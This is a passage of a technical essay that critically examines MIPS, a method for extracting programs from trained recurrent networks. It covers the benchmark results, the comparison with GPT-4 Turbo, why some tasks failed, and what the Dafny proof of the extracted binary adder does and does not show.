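| NOT, AND, OR and XOR | 4 | 4 | – |
| Parity and related bit counts | 7 | 5 | Parity of the last four bits; number of bits so far modulo 2 |
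| Absolute values and equality | 4 | 3 | Difference between two absolute values |
| Addition in bases 2 to 7 | 6 | 1 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running totals modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | Modulo 4 to 8 |
| Division of binary numbers | 3 | 0 | Division by 3, 5 and 7 |
| Majority | 3 | 0 | Most frequent of two, three or four possible numbers |
| Minimum and maximum so far | 2 | 0 | Both |
| Bit patterns | 4 | 0 | Palindromes; balanced parentheses; alternation in the last three or four bits |
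| Number properties | 3 | 0 | Detecting even numbers; counting them; detecting perfect squares |
| Dithering (turning grey pixels black or white) | 1 | 0 | Dithering |
| **Total** | **62** | **32** | |

Nineteen of the 32 successful programs are linear. They only add, subtract and copy numbers, with constant offsets. These are the sums, the delays, the difference, the three moving objects and the bit operations NOT and shift. Nine others work on bits: binary addition, AND, OR, XOR, four kinds of parity, and the running total of products modulo 2. The remaining four apply a nonlinear rule to larger integers, and only these needed the brute-force formula search.

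The results divide the same way by network. MIPS solved 22 of the 24 tasks whose network has an affine update function, but only 10 of the other 38. The two affine tasks it failed were the magnetic field and "number of bits seen so far mod 2". The correct output for the second is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, whatever the input, and `next_a = 1 - a` would produce it. Its network has a single hidden number, no middle layers and a reported error of zero, but MIPS still returned no correct program.

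Easy learning did not make extraction easy either. MIPS solved just two of the eight tasks that involve majorities, minimums, maximums or absolute values, the operations that the researchers had favoured. (The next section discusses the causes of the failures.)

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model. For each task, the model received a list "x" of ten inputs and a list "y" of the ten matching outputs, without a description of the task. The prompt told it to find a formula that turns x into y and then to write the formula in Python. It had three attempts, and one success was enough. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks:

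| Solved by | Number | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 19 | NOT, AND, OR, XOR; parity of the last two bits; sum of all numbers; sums of the last 4 to 7; current number; numbers 1 to 5 steps back; shifted bits; absolute value; running total modulo 3 |
| MIPS only | 13 | Binary addition; parity of the last three bits, of all bits, of the zeros and of a sum of products; sums of the last 2 and 3 numbers; difference, absolute difference and equality of the last two numbers; three moving objects |
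| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 | Base 6 addition; division by 3; minimum; maximum; majority of two possible numbers; detecting even numbers; difference between two absolute values; number of bits modulo 2; palindromes; alternation in the last four bits; dithering |
| Neither | 19 | All others |

Michaud and colleagues call the two methods "highly complementary". They stress that the benchmark can show whether MIPS solves some tasks on which a language model fails, but never that MIPS outperforms a language model. Lad, one of the ten co-authors, is less careful in the abstract of the master's thesis *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024), which describes MIPS as "outperforming GPT-4 in 13 unique challenges" and doesn't mention the 11 tasks that only GPT-4 Turbo solved.

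The word "highly" is also questionable. If two methods solve 32 and 30 of 62 tasks and their successes are unrelated, we should expect both to solve about 15 of the same tasks (32 × 30 / 62) and MIPS alone to solve about 17. They shared 19, slightly more than expected by chance. Together they solved 43 tasks, which is useful, but almost any two methods with these scores would solve more tasks together than either does alone.

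### An erratic pattern

GPT-4 Turbo's results don't follow the difficulty of the tasks:

- It solved addition in base 6, but not in bases 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7.
- It found the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers, but not of the last two or three.
- It found the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers, but not their plain difference.
- It recognized alternation in the last four bits, but not in the last three.

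A model that can do base 6 addition can probably do base 5 too, so chance is a more likely explanation for the different results. If the model has a 20% chance of finding the right program in each attempt, its chance of solving the task in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the published 0 or 1 is close to a coin toss. Another run could easily change the list of 13 tasks that only MIPS solves.

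The prompt also contained very little information. Ten inputs and ten outputs are only one example of a task that works on lists, while the networks processed 41 to 82 million lists during training (not necessarily all different). In the perfect squares task, if the inputs are random numbers from 0 to 99, as in several other tasks, each has a 10% chance of being a square. About 35% of lists then contain no square, and nobody could infer the task from the resulting output of ten zeros.

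MIPS had the millions of lists, while GPT-4 Turbo had to make up for the missing examples with what it had learned from human code, so the two methods were solving different problems. The published description also doesn't explain how the second input fitted into the list x for tasks with two inputs, such as binary addition.

The way GPT-4 Turbo's code was tested could also have raised its score. The prompt asked the model to write a test that uses elements of the same lists and prints "Success" or "Failure". A separate program then ran the code "to determine if it successfully completes the task". Michaud and colleagues require 100% accuracy, but they don't say whether this run included new lists. If it did not, a program could pass by fitting ten numbers, which might explain some of the stranger successes, such as base 6 addition and palindromes.

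### Newer models and programming by example

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 62 tasks with a newer language model. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of the tasks, but to compare MIPS with its own method for extracting programs from another kind of network. Evidence about newer language models therefore has to come from other tests of programming by example.

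The closest comparison is *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models could reconstruct 1,114 hidden functions of 2 to 74 lines, written in ordinary Python. Each model started with ten examples and could choose further inputs to see their outputs, up to 30 examples in total. It could also submit two programs for checking. The checking tools searched for an input on which the program and the hidden function gave different outputs, and the model could use this counterexample to correct its program.

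When functions had neutral names, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 52.7%, and GPT-4o reached 28.7%. With the original names, such as `is_palindrome`, o3-mini rose to 59.5% and GPT-4o to 37.8%. o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, also needed fewer examples, averaging 16 compared with 25 for GPT-4o.

These percentages don't apply to the MIPS benchmark, because most of the hidden functions come from a collection that includes competition problems and are often more complicated than a running sum. But the test is much fairer than the one from January 2024, because the models could request the examples they needed and the checkers looked for mistakes on new inputs.

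Chan and Cotterell used the same functions to test six small open models. With their method of choosing questions, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 33.4% of the tasks when it started with one example and 41.5% when it started with ten, although it could ask for more examples in both cases. They also found that all six models were overconfident. The group of programs to which a model gave the highest probability was correct far less often than that probability implied.

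Other tests use chains of text replacements, and the solver has to find the steps from examples of words before and after the whole chain. The order of the steps matters. Replacing every a with b and then every b with c turns "aba" into "ccc", but the opposite order gives "bcb". According to *PBEBench* (2025), even strong reasoning models, including GPT-5, fail on long chains.

*ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 72.4% of the easier tasks, which have two to five steps, in one attempt. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved 62.5% in one attempt and 93.8% with up to 32 attempts. This large gain from retrying suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's limit of three attempts also affected its results.

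ReaComp also provides current evidence that language models and symbolic search can help each other. The researchers gave coding agents about 100 records of a language model's reasoning on such tasks and had them write search programs. The finished programs run without a language model. On the harder set, with up to 20 steps, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, up to 32 attempts | 68.4% |
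| Seven search programs combined | 84.7% |
| Search programs first, then gpt-oss-120b | 85.8% |

The search programs added 17.4 percentage points to the language model's score, while the language model added only 1.1 to theirs. On the easier set, combining them raised the score only from 93.8% to 93.9%, so the benefit of combining them depends on how difficult the tasks are. These results aren't evidence for MIPS, because language models wrote the search programs and no trained RNN was involved.

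For more recent models, there are results on logical rules. In Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, each problem consists of several small worlds whose objects have properties and relations. Some objects carry a label, and the model has to find one logical formula that picks out exactly these objects. The best scores vary greatly between the three kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Best model | Solved |
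|---|---|---|
| All facts visible | Grok4 | 50.7% |
| Extra worlds that the formula must not fit | GPT-5.2 | 82.5% |
| Some facts hidden | GPT-5.4 | 93.5% |

The last kind is more lenient than it sounds, because a formula counts as correct if any way of filling in the hidden facts makes it fit. GPT-5.4's score drops to 64.0% if we accept only formulas not much longer than the one used to create the problem.

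Length matters because long formulas often just list special cases. Batzoglou tested correct answers on new worlds and found that compact formulas generalized far better than needlessly long ones. A model can therefore satisfy every example without finding the rule. GPT-4 Turbo's results carry the same risk if its programs were run only on the lists in the prompt.

### Can the claim of complementarity still rest on this comparison?

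The comparison can't support a claim about current language models. It used a model from January 2024 with one example per task, and the model's programs may have been checked on that same example. The 13 programs that only MIPS found are very short. A current model that can run code and look at a few hundred examples would very probably find most of them, including the sum of the last two numbers. None of the newer tests shows that such simple tasks are still difficult for language models.

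Regardless of these scores, MIPS has the advantage of deriving its program from a particular network's hidden states, while a language model given only inputs and outputs writes a program for the task. For AND, a language model could write `c and d`, which is better than the MIPS program but contains no information about how the network stores anything. If two networks give the same answers by different methods, their examples are identical, so a language model given only those examples cannot distinguish the networks.

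## Why did the other tasks fail?

Michaud and colleagues name two main causes for the 30 failures. In some tasks, the integer autoencoder assigned the wrong whole number to a few hidden states. In others, the network did not store bits or whole numbers. They give four tasks as examples and leave the other 26 unexplained. They published only the successful programs, so we can't check their remark that many tasks failed narrowly.

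The published network sizes, losses and search limits point to further causes. These are inferences, which the paper does not test.

### A table with a few wrong numbers

The example of the first cause is Diff_Abs_Values, which subtracts the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. If the inputs are −7 and then 4, the answer is 4 − 7 = −3. According to Michaud and colleagues, the hidden states are still close to a finite state machine, but noise or nonlinearity leads to a few wrong integers in the lookup table. They say a person could still recognize the formula from the table, but MIPS can't.

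The formula search accepts a formula only if it is right on all 100 data points, so a single wrong row among them rules out even the correct formula. Linear regression is less sensitive to errors, since a few wrong rows barely change the factors, and rounding then removes the difference. This may be one reason MIPS did so much better on affine tasks.

The proposed remedy is to find the formula on examples with a smaller range of numbers, then apply it to the full range. To see why this might help, suppose the calculated grid spacing is slightly too small, so that every label comes out 0.52% too large before rounding. Labels up to 96 still round to the right number, but 97, 98 and 99 become 98, 99 and 100. If the numbers only go up to 9, every label still rounds correctly even with a 5% error.

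The network itself may not have been noisy. We can estimate the typical output error from the loss L as √(e²ᴸ − 1), which is exact if all errors have the same size. For Diff_Abs_Values this gives about 0.0025, which is tiny compared with the gap between whole numbers. An error in the remembered number would also affect the next output, so the memory must usually be accurate too. A low average loss doesn't rule out a few large errors, but the wrong integers may well come from the grid calculation. If so, accepting formulas that are right on, say, 95 of the 100 points might be enough.

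A second obstacle may be that MIPS often stores numbers with an offset. In the program for the absolute difference, for example, one variable is the input plus 100. That offset cancels out when the program subtracts one stored number from another. In Diff_Abs_Values it would not, and the formula would become |x| − |a − 100|, which takes seven symbols, one more than the search allows.

### Memory hidden in the rounding

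The three majority tasks are examples of the second cause. In these tasks, the network should output the most frequent number so far at each step. Michaud and colleagues report that these networks used continuous variables, which breaks the assumption that an RNN is a finite state machine. They suggest extending MIPS with floating-point variables, which can hold decimals.

The network for the simplest majority task, in which every input is 0 or 1, has a single hidden number and an affine readout, so its output is the hidden number rescaled and shifted. The output has to be close to 0 or 1, but the hidden number also has to store how far ahead the more common input is. For example, the answer is 1 after both 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, but if two zeros follow, the majority is 1 in the first list and 0 in the second.

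The only place for this information is the part of the output that rounding removes. Here is an invented code that would work, if ties count as 0:

| Ones minus zeros | Output | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1 |

The trained network's typical output error is about 0.09, which is large enough to allow a code of this kind. The task of checking whether the parentheses so far are balanced has the same problem. Its network also has one hidden number and an affine readout, with a typical error of about 0.12. The correct output is 0 whether one parenthesis is open or four are, so the network must encode the number of open parentheses in small deviations of its output from 0.

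MIPS can sometimes handle such a code. It solved the task of computing the parity of the last two bits, even though the network has to fit four states into one number, two near 0 and two near 1, and its typical error is even larger, at nearly 0.19. MIPS presumably succeeded because four clusters can be read as two bits. The lead in a majority task can take many more values, and nothing in training keeps them evenly spaced.

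A count squeezed into a small range could also form separate clusters instead of varying continuously. If those clusters were not on a regular grid and their number was not a power of two, the network would be a finite state machine that MIPS cannot read.

The search for a small network may have caused this problem. A much simpler network could keep the lead as an ordinary whole number:

next h = h + 2x − 1

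y = max(0, h) − max(0, h − 1)

Each 1 raises h by one, and each 0 lowers it by one. The output is 1 if h is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. This network has 10 adjustable numbers, while the one the search returned has 255, because its update function has 63 units in the middle layer. The search didn't return the simpler network because that network needs a middle layer in g, which the search avoids whenever possible.

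Floating-point variables would probably not be enough to produce a readable program from the larger network. Its update function can have dozens of linear pieces, and a formula for all of them would be about as long as the list of weights. Retraining with a nonlinear readout seems more promising.

### Too many clusters, or the wrong number

Trying every assignment of labels to clusters was feasible for the parity of the last two and the last three bits, which need four and eight clusters respectively. The parity of the last four bits needs 16, because the state has to include the last three bits and the current output. There are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to label them. Trying them all would take about eight months at a million per second, and MIPS has to find formulas for each one.

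This is very probably why the task failed. Its network has a typical output error of less than 0.001, so noise is an unlikely cause. Renaming the variables does not change a program's length, but even if MIPS skipped assignments that differ only in this way, 870 billion would remain.

Other tasks need a number of states that isn't a power of two:

| Task | What the state has to record | States | Solved |
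|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Whether the current bits contain no 1s, one 1 or two 1s | 3 | Yes |
| Alternation in the last three bits | Last bit; length of the alternating stretch (1, 2, or at least 3) | 6 | No |
| Alternation in the last four bits | Last bit; length of the alternating stretch (1, 2, 3, or at least 4) | 8 | No |
| Division by 3 | Remainder; latest digit of the result | 6 | No |
| Addition in base 3 | Latest digit of the sum; carry | 6 | No |

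Division by 3 has only three possible remainders, but the network needs six states here because it also has to store its latest output digit.

Six clusters do not correspond to a whole number of bits. MIPS could use three bits and leave two of the eight labels unused, which would give only 20,160 possible assignments of labels to clusters, but Michaud and colleagues do not describe this option.

But the table shows that this can't be the whole explanation. AND needs three states, and MIPS solved it by splitting one of them in two. That worked because the two halves had different input histories, which the program could track. If a network no longer stores the earlier inputs, any split of a cluster follows random noise, which no rule can predict.

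Alternation in the last four bits is a counterexample in the other direction, since it needs eight states and still failed. The start of the list may be the reason. Before the first bit, there is no last bit and no alternating stretch, so the network may need a ninth state. Whether it does depends on the correct outputs for the first three steps, which the task description doesn't specify. Parity needs no extra state, because its starting state is the same as its state after a row of zeros.

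These counts are also only minimums. Van Rossem and Saxe found that trained networks can keep more states than the task requires. MIPS has no step for merging the extra ones.

The palindrome task is inherently hard for a finite state machine because the number of states it needs grows with the length of the list. After five bits there are 32 possible strings, and each needs its own state because only its own mirror image completes it to a ten-bit palindrome. Even 32 clusters could be labelled in about 10³⁵ ways. No finite state machine can recognize palindromes of unlimited length.

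### Formulas that are too long

In base 3, the next digit of a sum is (b + c + d) % 3, where b is the carry and c and d are the new digits. In the solver's notation, this is `bc+d+3%`, which has seven symbols, one more than the search allows.

The same formula with a different number at the end works for bases 4 to 7, but MIPS failed on all of them. The limit did not affect binary addition because its inputs are bits, so MIPS could use the separate method for tables of bits. Base 4 supports this explanation because it has eight states, a power of two, but its digits are not bits. The networks for bases 3, 4 and 5 also have a reported loss of zero, so noise is an unlikely cause.

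The minimum and maximum tasks probably failed for a similar reason. The solver has no operation for the larger of two numbers. One way to build it is from the expression

a + b + |a − b|

which is twice the maximum. This already takes eight symbols, and the solver has no operation for halving the result. Another way is to start with a and add (b − a) only if b is larger, which takes ten.

The network has a much easier way. If the inputs are never negative, it can compute

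max(0, h − x) + max(0, x)

This equals h if h is larger, and x otherwise. It needs two units in the middle layer of f, exactly the number that the search found, and the whole network has only 11 adjustable numbers. Each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation that the solver lacks. If we add it to the solver under the symbol `R`, the maximum becomes `ba-Ra+`, which has six symbols and just fits. (If MIPS happened to store 99 minus the maximum, the formula would again be too long.)

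The remark about narrow failures seems justified for these tasks, since one more symbol or operation could have been enough. Detecting perfect squares is different because there is no obvious short formula that uses the solver's operations, and a program that lists the ten squares below 100 would be clearer anyway.

### Short formulas that MIPS missed

Formula length does not explain all the remaining failures. Several tasks have formulas within the limit:

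| Task | Formula | Symbols | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total modulo 3 | (a + x) % 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Running total modulo 4 to 8 | (a + x) % 4, and so on | 5 | No |
| Detecting even numbers | 1 if x % 2 is 0 | 4 | No |
| Counting even numbers | a, plus 1 if x % 2 is 0 | 6 | No |
| Division by 3: next remainder | (x − r) % 3 | 5 | No |
| Division by 3: next digit | 1 if r + x is greater than 1 | 5 | No |

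(The remainder r should become (2r + x) % 3, but 2r and −r leave the same remainder when divided by 3.)

The running totals are the clearest case because the formulas are identical except for one number. The typical output errors do not explain the difference either. They are between 0.02 and 0.05 for all six networks, and the solved one is at the upper end of this range. What changes is the size of the hidden state:

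| Modulus | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the hidden state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 67 |

One hidden number would be enough in every case, since the network only has to remember the current total. If the inputs run from 0 to 99, a network with one hidden number and 27 units in f could compute the total modulo 8. So the larger networks were probably needed because the smaller ones are hard to train.

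Extra hidden numbers make it harder to find the right label. With two hidden numbers, the four possible totals modulo 4 might form a parallelogram. MIPS would then describe each total with two coordinates, such as b and c, where the total a equals b + 2c. The formula (a + x) % 4 gives the next total, but it doesn't give the next value of either coordinate. The grid search also needs as many independent steps as there are hidden numbers. With 67 hidden numbers, eight tight clusters can provide at most seven of those steps, and noise would fill the other 60 directions.

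The full benchmark shows the same pattern. Of the 38 networks with a nonlinear update function, 24 have one or two hidden numbers, and MIPS solved 10 of those 24 tasks. It solved none of the 14 tasks whose networks have three or more. Extra hidden numbers are less of a problem in affine networks, because MIPS can calculate their grids from the weights. It solved tasks whose affine networks have up to seven hidden numbers.

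For running totals, a simple way around the difficulty is for MIPS to try the rounded output as a variable. The readout is affine, so it already combines the hidden numbers into a single output, which is close to a whole number. But MIPS would then hardly need the network, because the training examples already contain the correct outputs. Symbolic regression could look for a formula that computes the next output from the previous output and the current input. A program found this way would solve the task, but we still wouldn't know whether the network stores anything else.

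### Why two affine tasks failed

A weakness in the linear lattice finder may explain the two failures with an affine update function. The finder looks for the grid's basis vectors among the contributions of past inputs to the hidden state.

In the task "number of bits seen so far mod 2", the output alternates between 1 and 0, so the weights that multiply the input should be zero, and so should every candidate for a basis vector. If training left a weight of 0.00001 instead, the finder would use that as its step, and two hidden states 1 apart would get labels that differ by 100,000.

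The constant offset moves the hidden state in this network, but Michaud and colleagues leave it out of the calculation because they consider it irrelevant to the basis vectors. They could include it by treating it as an extra input that is always 1. The simpler majority network described above would need the same change, since an input of 1 adds 2 to its count while the constant subtracts 1.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because the hidden state should form just two clusters, which the Boolean autoencoder could encode as one bit. MIPS found programs that use bits for AND and OR, whose networks are also affine, so it is unclear why it did not find one here.

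The other failure is the object in a magnetic field. Its velocity has two components, v and w, which change as follows:

next v = v − w + first input

next w = w + v + second input

Without new inputs, each step turns the velocity by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by √2. An input's effect on the velocity therefore grows, and after nine more steps it is about 23 times as large.

The linear lattice finder chooses the longest candidates. For lists of ten inputs, these come from the first two steps, whose effects have had the most time to grow. The current and previous inputs would give the correct grid. The volume of the grid's cells doubles with each step further back, so going back eight steps makes them 2⁸ = 256 times too large. Only one in 256 real grid points then has whole-number coordinates, and rounding the others destroys information.

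None of the other affine tasks has an update that enlarges volumes. In the other three tasks with moving objects, the update preserves volume, so early and late contributions span equally large cells. In the tasks that delay the input or sum the last few numbers, old contributions disappear. If this explanation is right, choosing the most recent independent candidates instead of the longest ones would fix the problem.

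### How to tell the causes apart

A failure can come from the network, if its memory isn't discrete, or from the steps that label its hidden states and search for formulas. In a few cases, the published figures rule out the network as the cause. The networks for the minimum and maximum have one hidden number, an affine readout and a test loss of zero. The hidden number must therefore be an evenly scaled copy of the minimum or maximum, so its values form the kind of grid that MIPS looks for. The same argument applies to the network for alternating 1s and 0s.

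For the other tasks, one could sort the network's recorded hidden states into groups, then run the network on new lists and move the hidden state to the centre of its group after each step. If the outputs stay correct with a small number of groups, the network works as a small finite state machine and MIPS failed to extract it. If the outputs become wrong however the groups are chosen, the network depends on differences that the groups ignore. The number of groups has to be small because a separate group for every input history would leave the hidden states unchanged.

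A second experiment would distinguish failures caused by bad labels from those caused by a weak formula search. The benchmark's algorithms are known, so one can write a correct lookup table for each task and give it to the search. If formula length is the cause, the search should still fail on base 3 addition and the maximum. It should succeed on counting even numbers and on running totals modulo 4 to 8, where the labels seem to be the problem. Michaud and colleagues report neither experiment.

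Building networks whose internal values are discrete from the start also avoids the first question. Zhang and colleagues do this with their Discrete Transformer, which they contrast with MIPS, a method that has to approximate discrete states after training. A failed extraction from a network with discrete values can't be due to continuous memory.

The majority tasks would benefit most from the replacement test, because they are the only ones whose failure the authors blame on continuous memory. For lists of 0s and 1s, the natural groups are the possible differences between the number of 1s and the number of 0s. If the network still answers correctly after each hidden state is moved to the centre of its group, it has learned to count, and "continuous computation" is the wrong diagnosis. Testing longer lists would also help. A network that keeps its count within the rounding range can only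 count up to some limit, so a program with an unlimited counter could solve the task correctly and still describe the network poorly.

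## What does a formal proof about the extracted program establish?

Formal verification aims to show that a program works on every permitted input, not just those someone has tested, with a proof that a computer checks. Such a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Michaud and colleagues verified their binary adder in Dafny, a programming language in which the specification is part of the code. They report no proofs for the other 31 successful programs.

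### How Dafny checks a program

A Dafny programmer writes ordinary code and adds annotations, mainly of these kinds:

| Annotation | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | `requires r - p > 1` | Must be true before the code runs |
| Postcondition | `ensures p < q < r` | Must be true when the code has finished |
| Loop invariant | `invariant 0 <= i <= n` | Must be true before the loop and after every round of it |

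The first two examples come from *Software Specification*, a course at Instituto Superior Técnico. They are for code that should find a whole number q strictly between p and r by calculating (p + r) / 2 and rounding down. This works for 3 and 6, where it gives 4, but not for 3 and 4, where it gives 3. The precondition excludes pairs like 3 and 4, and the postcondition is true for all the others.

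To check this, Dafny translates the code and its annotations into logical statements. A separate program called a solver then tries to prove them for all permitted values, rather than testing individual numbers.

Loops are harder because the number of rounds may not be known in advance. The third example, from *Getting Started with Dafny* by Koenig and Leino, is a loop that starts with i = 0 and adds 1 to i as long as i is less than n. The invariant is that i is at most n. Dafny proves that this is true at the start, and that if it is true before a round, it is still true afterwards. It is therefore true after any number of rounds. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n, so by the invariant it must equal n.

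Dafny also proves that loops end and that the code never reads past the end of a list. If it reports an error, the program may still be correct. According to the Dafny guide, an error means either that the code and the specification disagree or that the solver failed to find the proof.

### The proof for the adder

Michaud and colleagues first converted the Python program to Dafny. The two versions differ in several small ways:

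| Python program from MIPS | Dafny version |
|---|---|
| Digits are 0 or 1 | Digits are `false` or `true` |
| `b ^ c ^ d` calculates the new digit | `XOR(b, XOR(s[i], t[i]))` |
| `b+c+d>1` calculates the new carry | The same sum, after converting each value to 0 or 1 |
| `a` stores the new digit | The digit goes straight into the list of results, and `a` has no use |
| Temporary names protect the old carry | The code calculates the digit before it changes the carry |

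The precondition is that both input lists have exactly ten digits. The most important loop invariant describes the carry `b` at the start of each column. If p and q are the two input digits in the previous column and r is the digit that the program wrote there, the invariant amounts to

```
b == (i > 0 && (p || q) && !(r && p != q))
```

In Dafny, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or", `!` means "not" and `!=` means "is different from". The formula works out the carry from digits that are still in the lists, so it does not need the earlier carries:

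| Previous input digits | Digit written | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

In the middle rows, exactly one input digit is 1, so the column's total is 1 without an incoming carry and 2 with one. If the written digit is 0, the total must be 2, so there is a new carry.

At the first column, i is 0, so the formula gives `false`, which is also the starting value of `b`. For each later column, the solver must check that the program's rule for the carry gives the value in the table. A second invariant is that every digit written so far is the XOR of the two input digits and the carry.

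When the loop ends, the second invariant covers all ten digits, which proves one of the postconditions. But that postcondition does little more than restate the program's own rule, so someone who doubts the rule would have no reason to trust the postcondition.

The last postcondition is more convincing. It converts each input list to a 10-bit vector, which Dafny can treat as a number. It then adds the two vectors with Dafny's built-in addition, converts the sum back to a list, and requires the program's output to equal that list. Dafny verified this postcondition too.

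### What people had to write

The work was divided as follows:

| Part | Done by |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules for the digit and the carry | MIPS |
| Translating the program to Dafny | People |
| Writing the specification | People |
| Writing the invariants | People |
| Checking the proof | Dafny and its solver |

Michaud and colleagues call this "manual work" that should ideally be automated. The finished Dafny file has 112 lines, including blank ones, while the Python program has 11.

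Writing the invariants requires understanding the program. In the program that sums the last two numbers, for instance, one would need to state that `a` is that sum and `b` is 99 minus the last number. MIPS doesn't supply these meanings, so a person or a language model has to find them before Dafny can check the program.

Dafny can prove only that the code matches its specification, so the specification needs the most care. The Dafny guide gives the example of an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is never negative, which a method that always returns 0 would satisfy. Similarly, one of the adder's three postconditions requires only that the output have ten digits, so a program that always returns ten zeros would satisfy it. The other two rule out such a program, because each determines every digit of the output.

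### What exactly is the theorem?

Dafny has proved that, for every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, the translated program returns the same ten digits as Dafny's built-in addition of 10-bit vectors. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such pairs. The network's test batch contained 65,536 examples, so it covered at most a sixteenth of these pairs.

The program and built-in addition of 10-bit vectors both drop any carry out of the tenth column, so both give 176 for 600 + 600 instead of 1,200. They drop a carry for 523,776 pairs, just under half of the total. The theorem is still true, but "correct" here means correct apart from multiples of 1,024. If the specification had required the ordinary sum, the proof would have failed.

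Michaud and colleagues write that the proof shows that the program "correctly adds *any* binary numbers", not just those in the test set. This claim is broader than what they proved. The Python loop always runs ten times, so the program ignores the last two columns of twelve-digit inputs and stops with an error on nine-digit inputs.

For inputs this short, a proof is unnecessary because a computer could run the Python program on all 1,048,576 pairs in well under a minute and compare each result with the right answer. Testing the Python program directly would also avoid any doubt about the translation to Dafny.

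A proof would be more useful for the programs that work with larger numbers. A list of ten numbers from 0 to 99 has 10²⁰ possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years. With the right invariants, Dafny could verify the program for the sum of the last two numbers without running it on any of these lists.

### A proof for every length

To add numbers of any length, the program needs two edits. The loop has to run once for each digit in the input, and the program has to append the final carry to the output. (Without the second edit, one could still prove that an n-digit result is correct apart from multiples of 2ⁿ.)

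The specification also has to change, because 10-bit vectors have a fixed length. It can use ordinary whole numbers instead. Let S and T be the values of the input digits processed so far, and R the value of the digits written so far. After i columns, the invariant is

S + T = R + 2ⁱ · b

In 6 + 7, the first two columns contain the binary numbers 10 and 11, which are 2 and 3. The program has written 01, which is 1, and the carry is 1, so the equation is 2 + 3 = 1 + 4 · 1.

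To prove that the next column preserves the equation, we only need to know that

s + t + b = r + 2b′

where s and t are the new input digits, r is the new output digit and b′ is the new carry. There are eight cases to check, and they are the eight rows of the table from which MIPS derived its rules. At the end of the loop, R plus the value of the final carry is the full sum, whatever the length.

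The documentation of Imandra, another system for proving properties of programs, contains a proof of this kind for an adder. The adder was written by hand, but it uses the same rules for the digit and the carry, and keeps the final carry. The theorem covers any two lists of equal length. Imandra proved it by induction in about two seconds, without intermediate results from the user.

The Metamath Proof Explorer, a library of machine-checked mathematics, contains a similar theorem called *sadadd*. It treats whole numbers as infinite sequences of bits, so there is no last column whose carry could be lost. Proving the adder correct for every length would therefore have been quite feasible.

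### The network is not part of the theorem

The Dafny file contains no weights or hidden states, and its proof would be just as valid if a person had written the adder and no network existed. The theorem therefore can't show that the network adds correctly or computes the same function as the program.

Dafny doesn't check the translation from Python either. This program is short enough to compare the two versions line by line, and the differences listed above are harmless. For a longer program, a translation mistake could mean that the proof is about the wrong code. One could avoid this by having Dafny generate the Python from the verified version and running that, but one would then have to trust Dafny's compiler.

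The importance of the gap between network and program depends on the program's purpose. The gap hardly matters if the program replaces the network, because the network served to find the algorithm and nobody will run it again. If the network gave a wrong answer for one pair of numbers that no test included, users would still get the right answer from the program.

The same mistake is serious if the network stays in use and the program is meant to explain it. Someone who reads the program would expect the right answer, but the network gives the wrong one. Proving that the program is always correct therefore guarantees that it is wrong as an explanation of the network on that input.

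The email network from Weiss and colleagues had a perfect test score but accepted some strings without an @ sign. Verifying a correct program for recognizing email addresses would not have revealed these mistakes. MIPS makes such differences between network and program more likely to go unnoticed because it rounds weights and hidden states, which can remove the network's errors from the program.

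### How to connect the proof to the network

For ten-digit addition, one could also run the network on all 1,048,576 pairs. If its rounded outputs always matched the program's, the two would compute the same function on these inputs. Michaud and colleagues do not report such a test, but the network would very probably pass, since its published loss is zero.

Equal outputs still wouldn't show that the network uses the same method. For that, we have to compare the hidden states with the program's variables. We could draw a small region around each of the addition network's four clusters, which stand for the combinations of `a` and `b`, and try to prove three things:

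- The all-zero starting state lies in the region for `a` = 0 and `b` = 0.
- From any point in a region, each pair of input digits leads to the region that the program's rules predict.
- At every point in a region, the output rounds to the right digit.

This is a loop invariant for the network, namely that the hidden state is always in the region that matches the program's variables. If all three statements are true, the network and the program agree at every step, for inputs of any length.

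The second statement requires 16 checks, one for each combination of four regions and four digit pairs. The update function has four units that replace negative numbers with zero, so it consists of at most 16 affine pieces for each digit pair. That makes at most 256 small problems with linear inequalities, which a computer can solve easily. The regions need a small safety margin because computers round decimals. The proof would fail if small deviations grew from step to step until the network's state left its region, and the network might then add ten-digit numbers correctly but fail on hundred-digit numbers.

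Larger networks are much harder to analyse. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues applied formal verification directly to RNNs that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making, and describe reasoning about such a network's behaviour as challenging. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call neural network verification a new and rapidly developing field that has so far concentrated on efficient algorithms and tools.

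Even a complete proof for the addition network would not show that only one program fits it. If we swapped the labels of two clusters, as in the longer adder that MIPS rejected, the new program would pass the same checks. Both programs would describe the network accurately, but the shorter one would be easier to read.

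## Why distill AI systems into verified software, and what are the objections?

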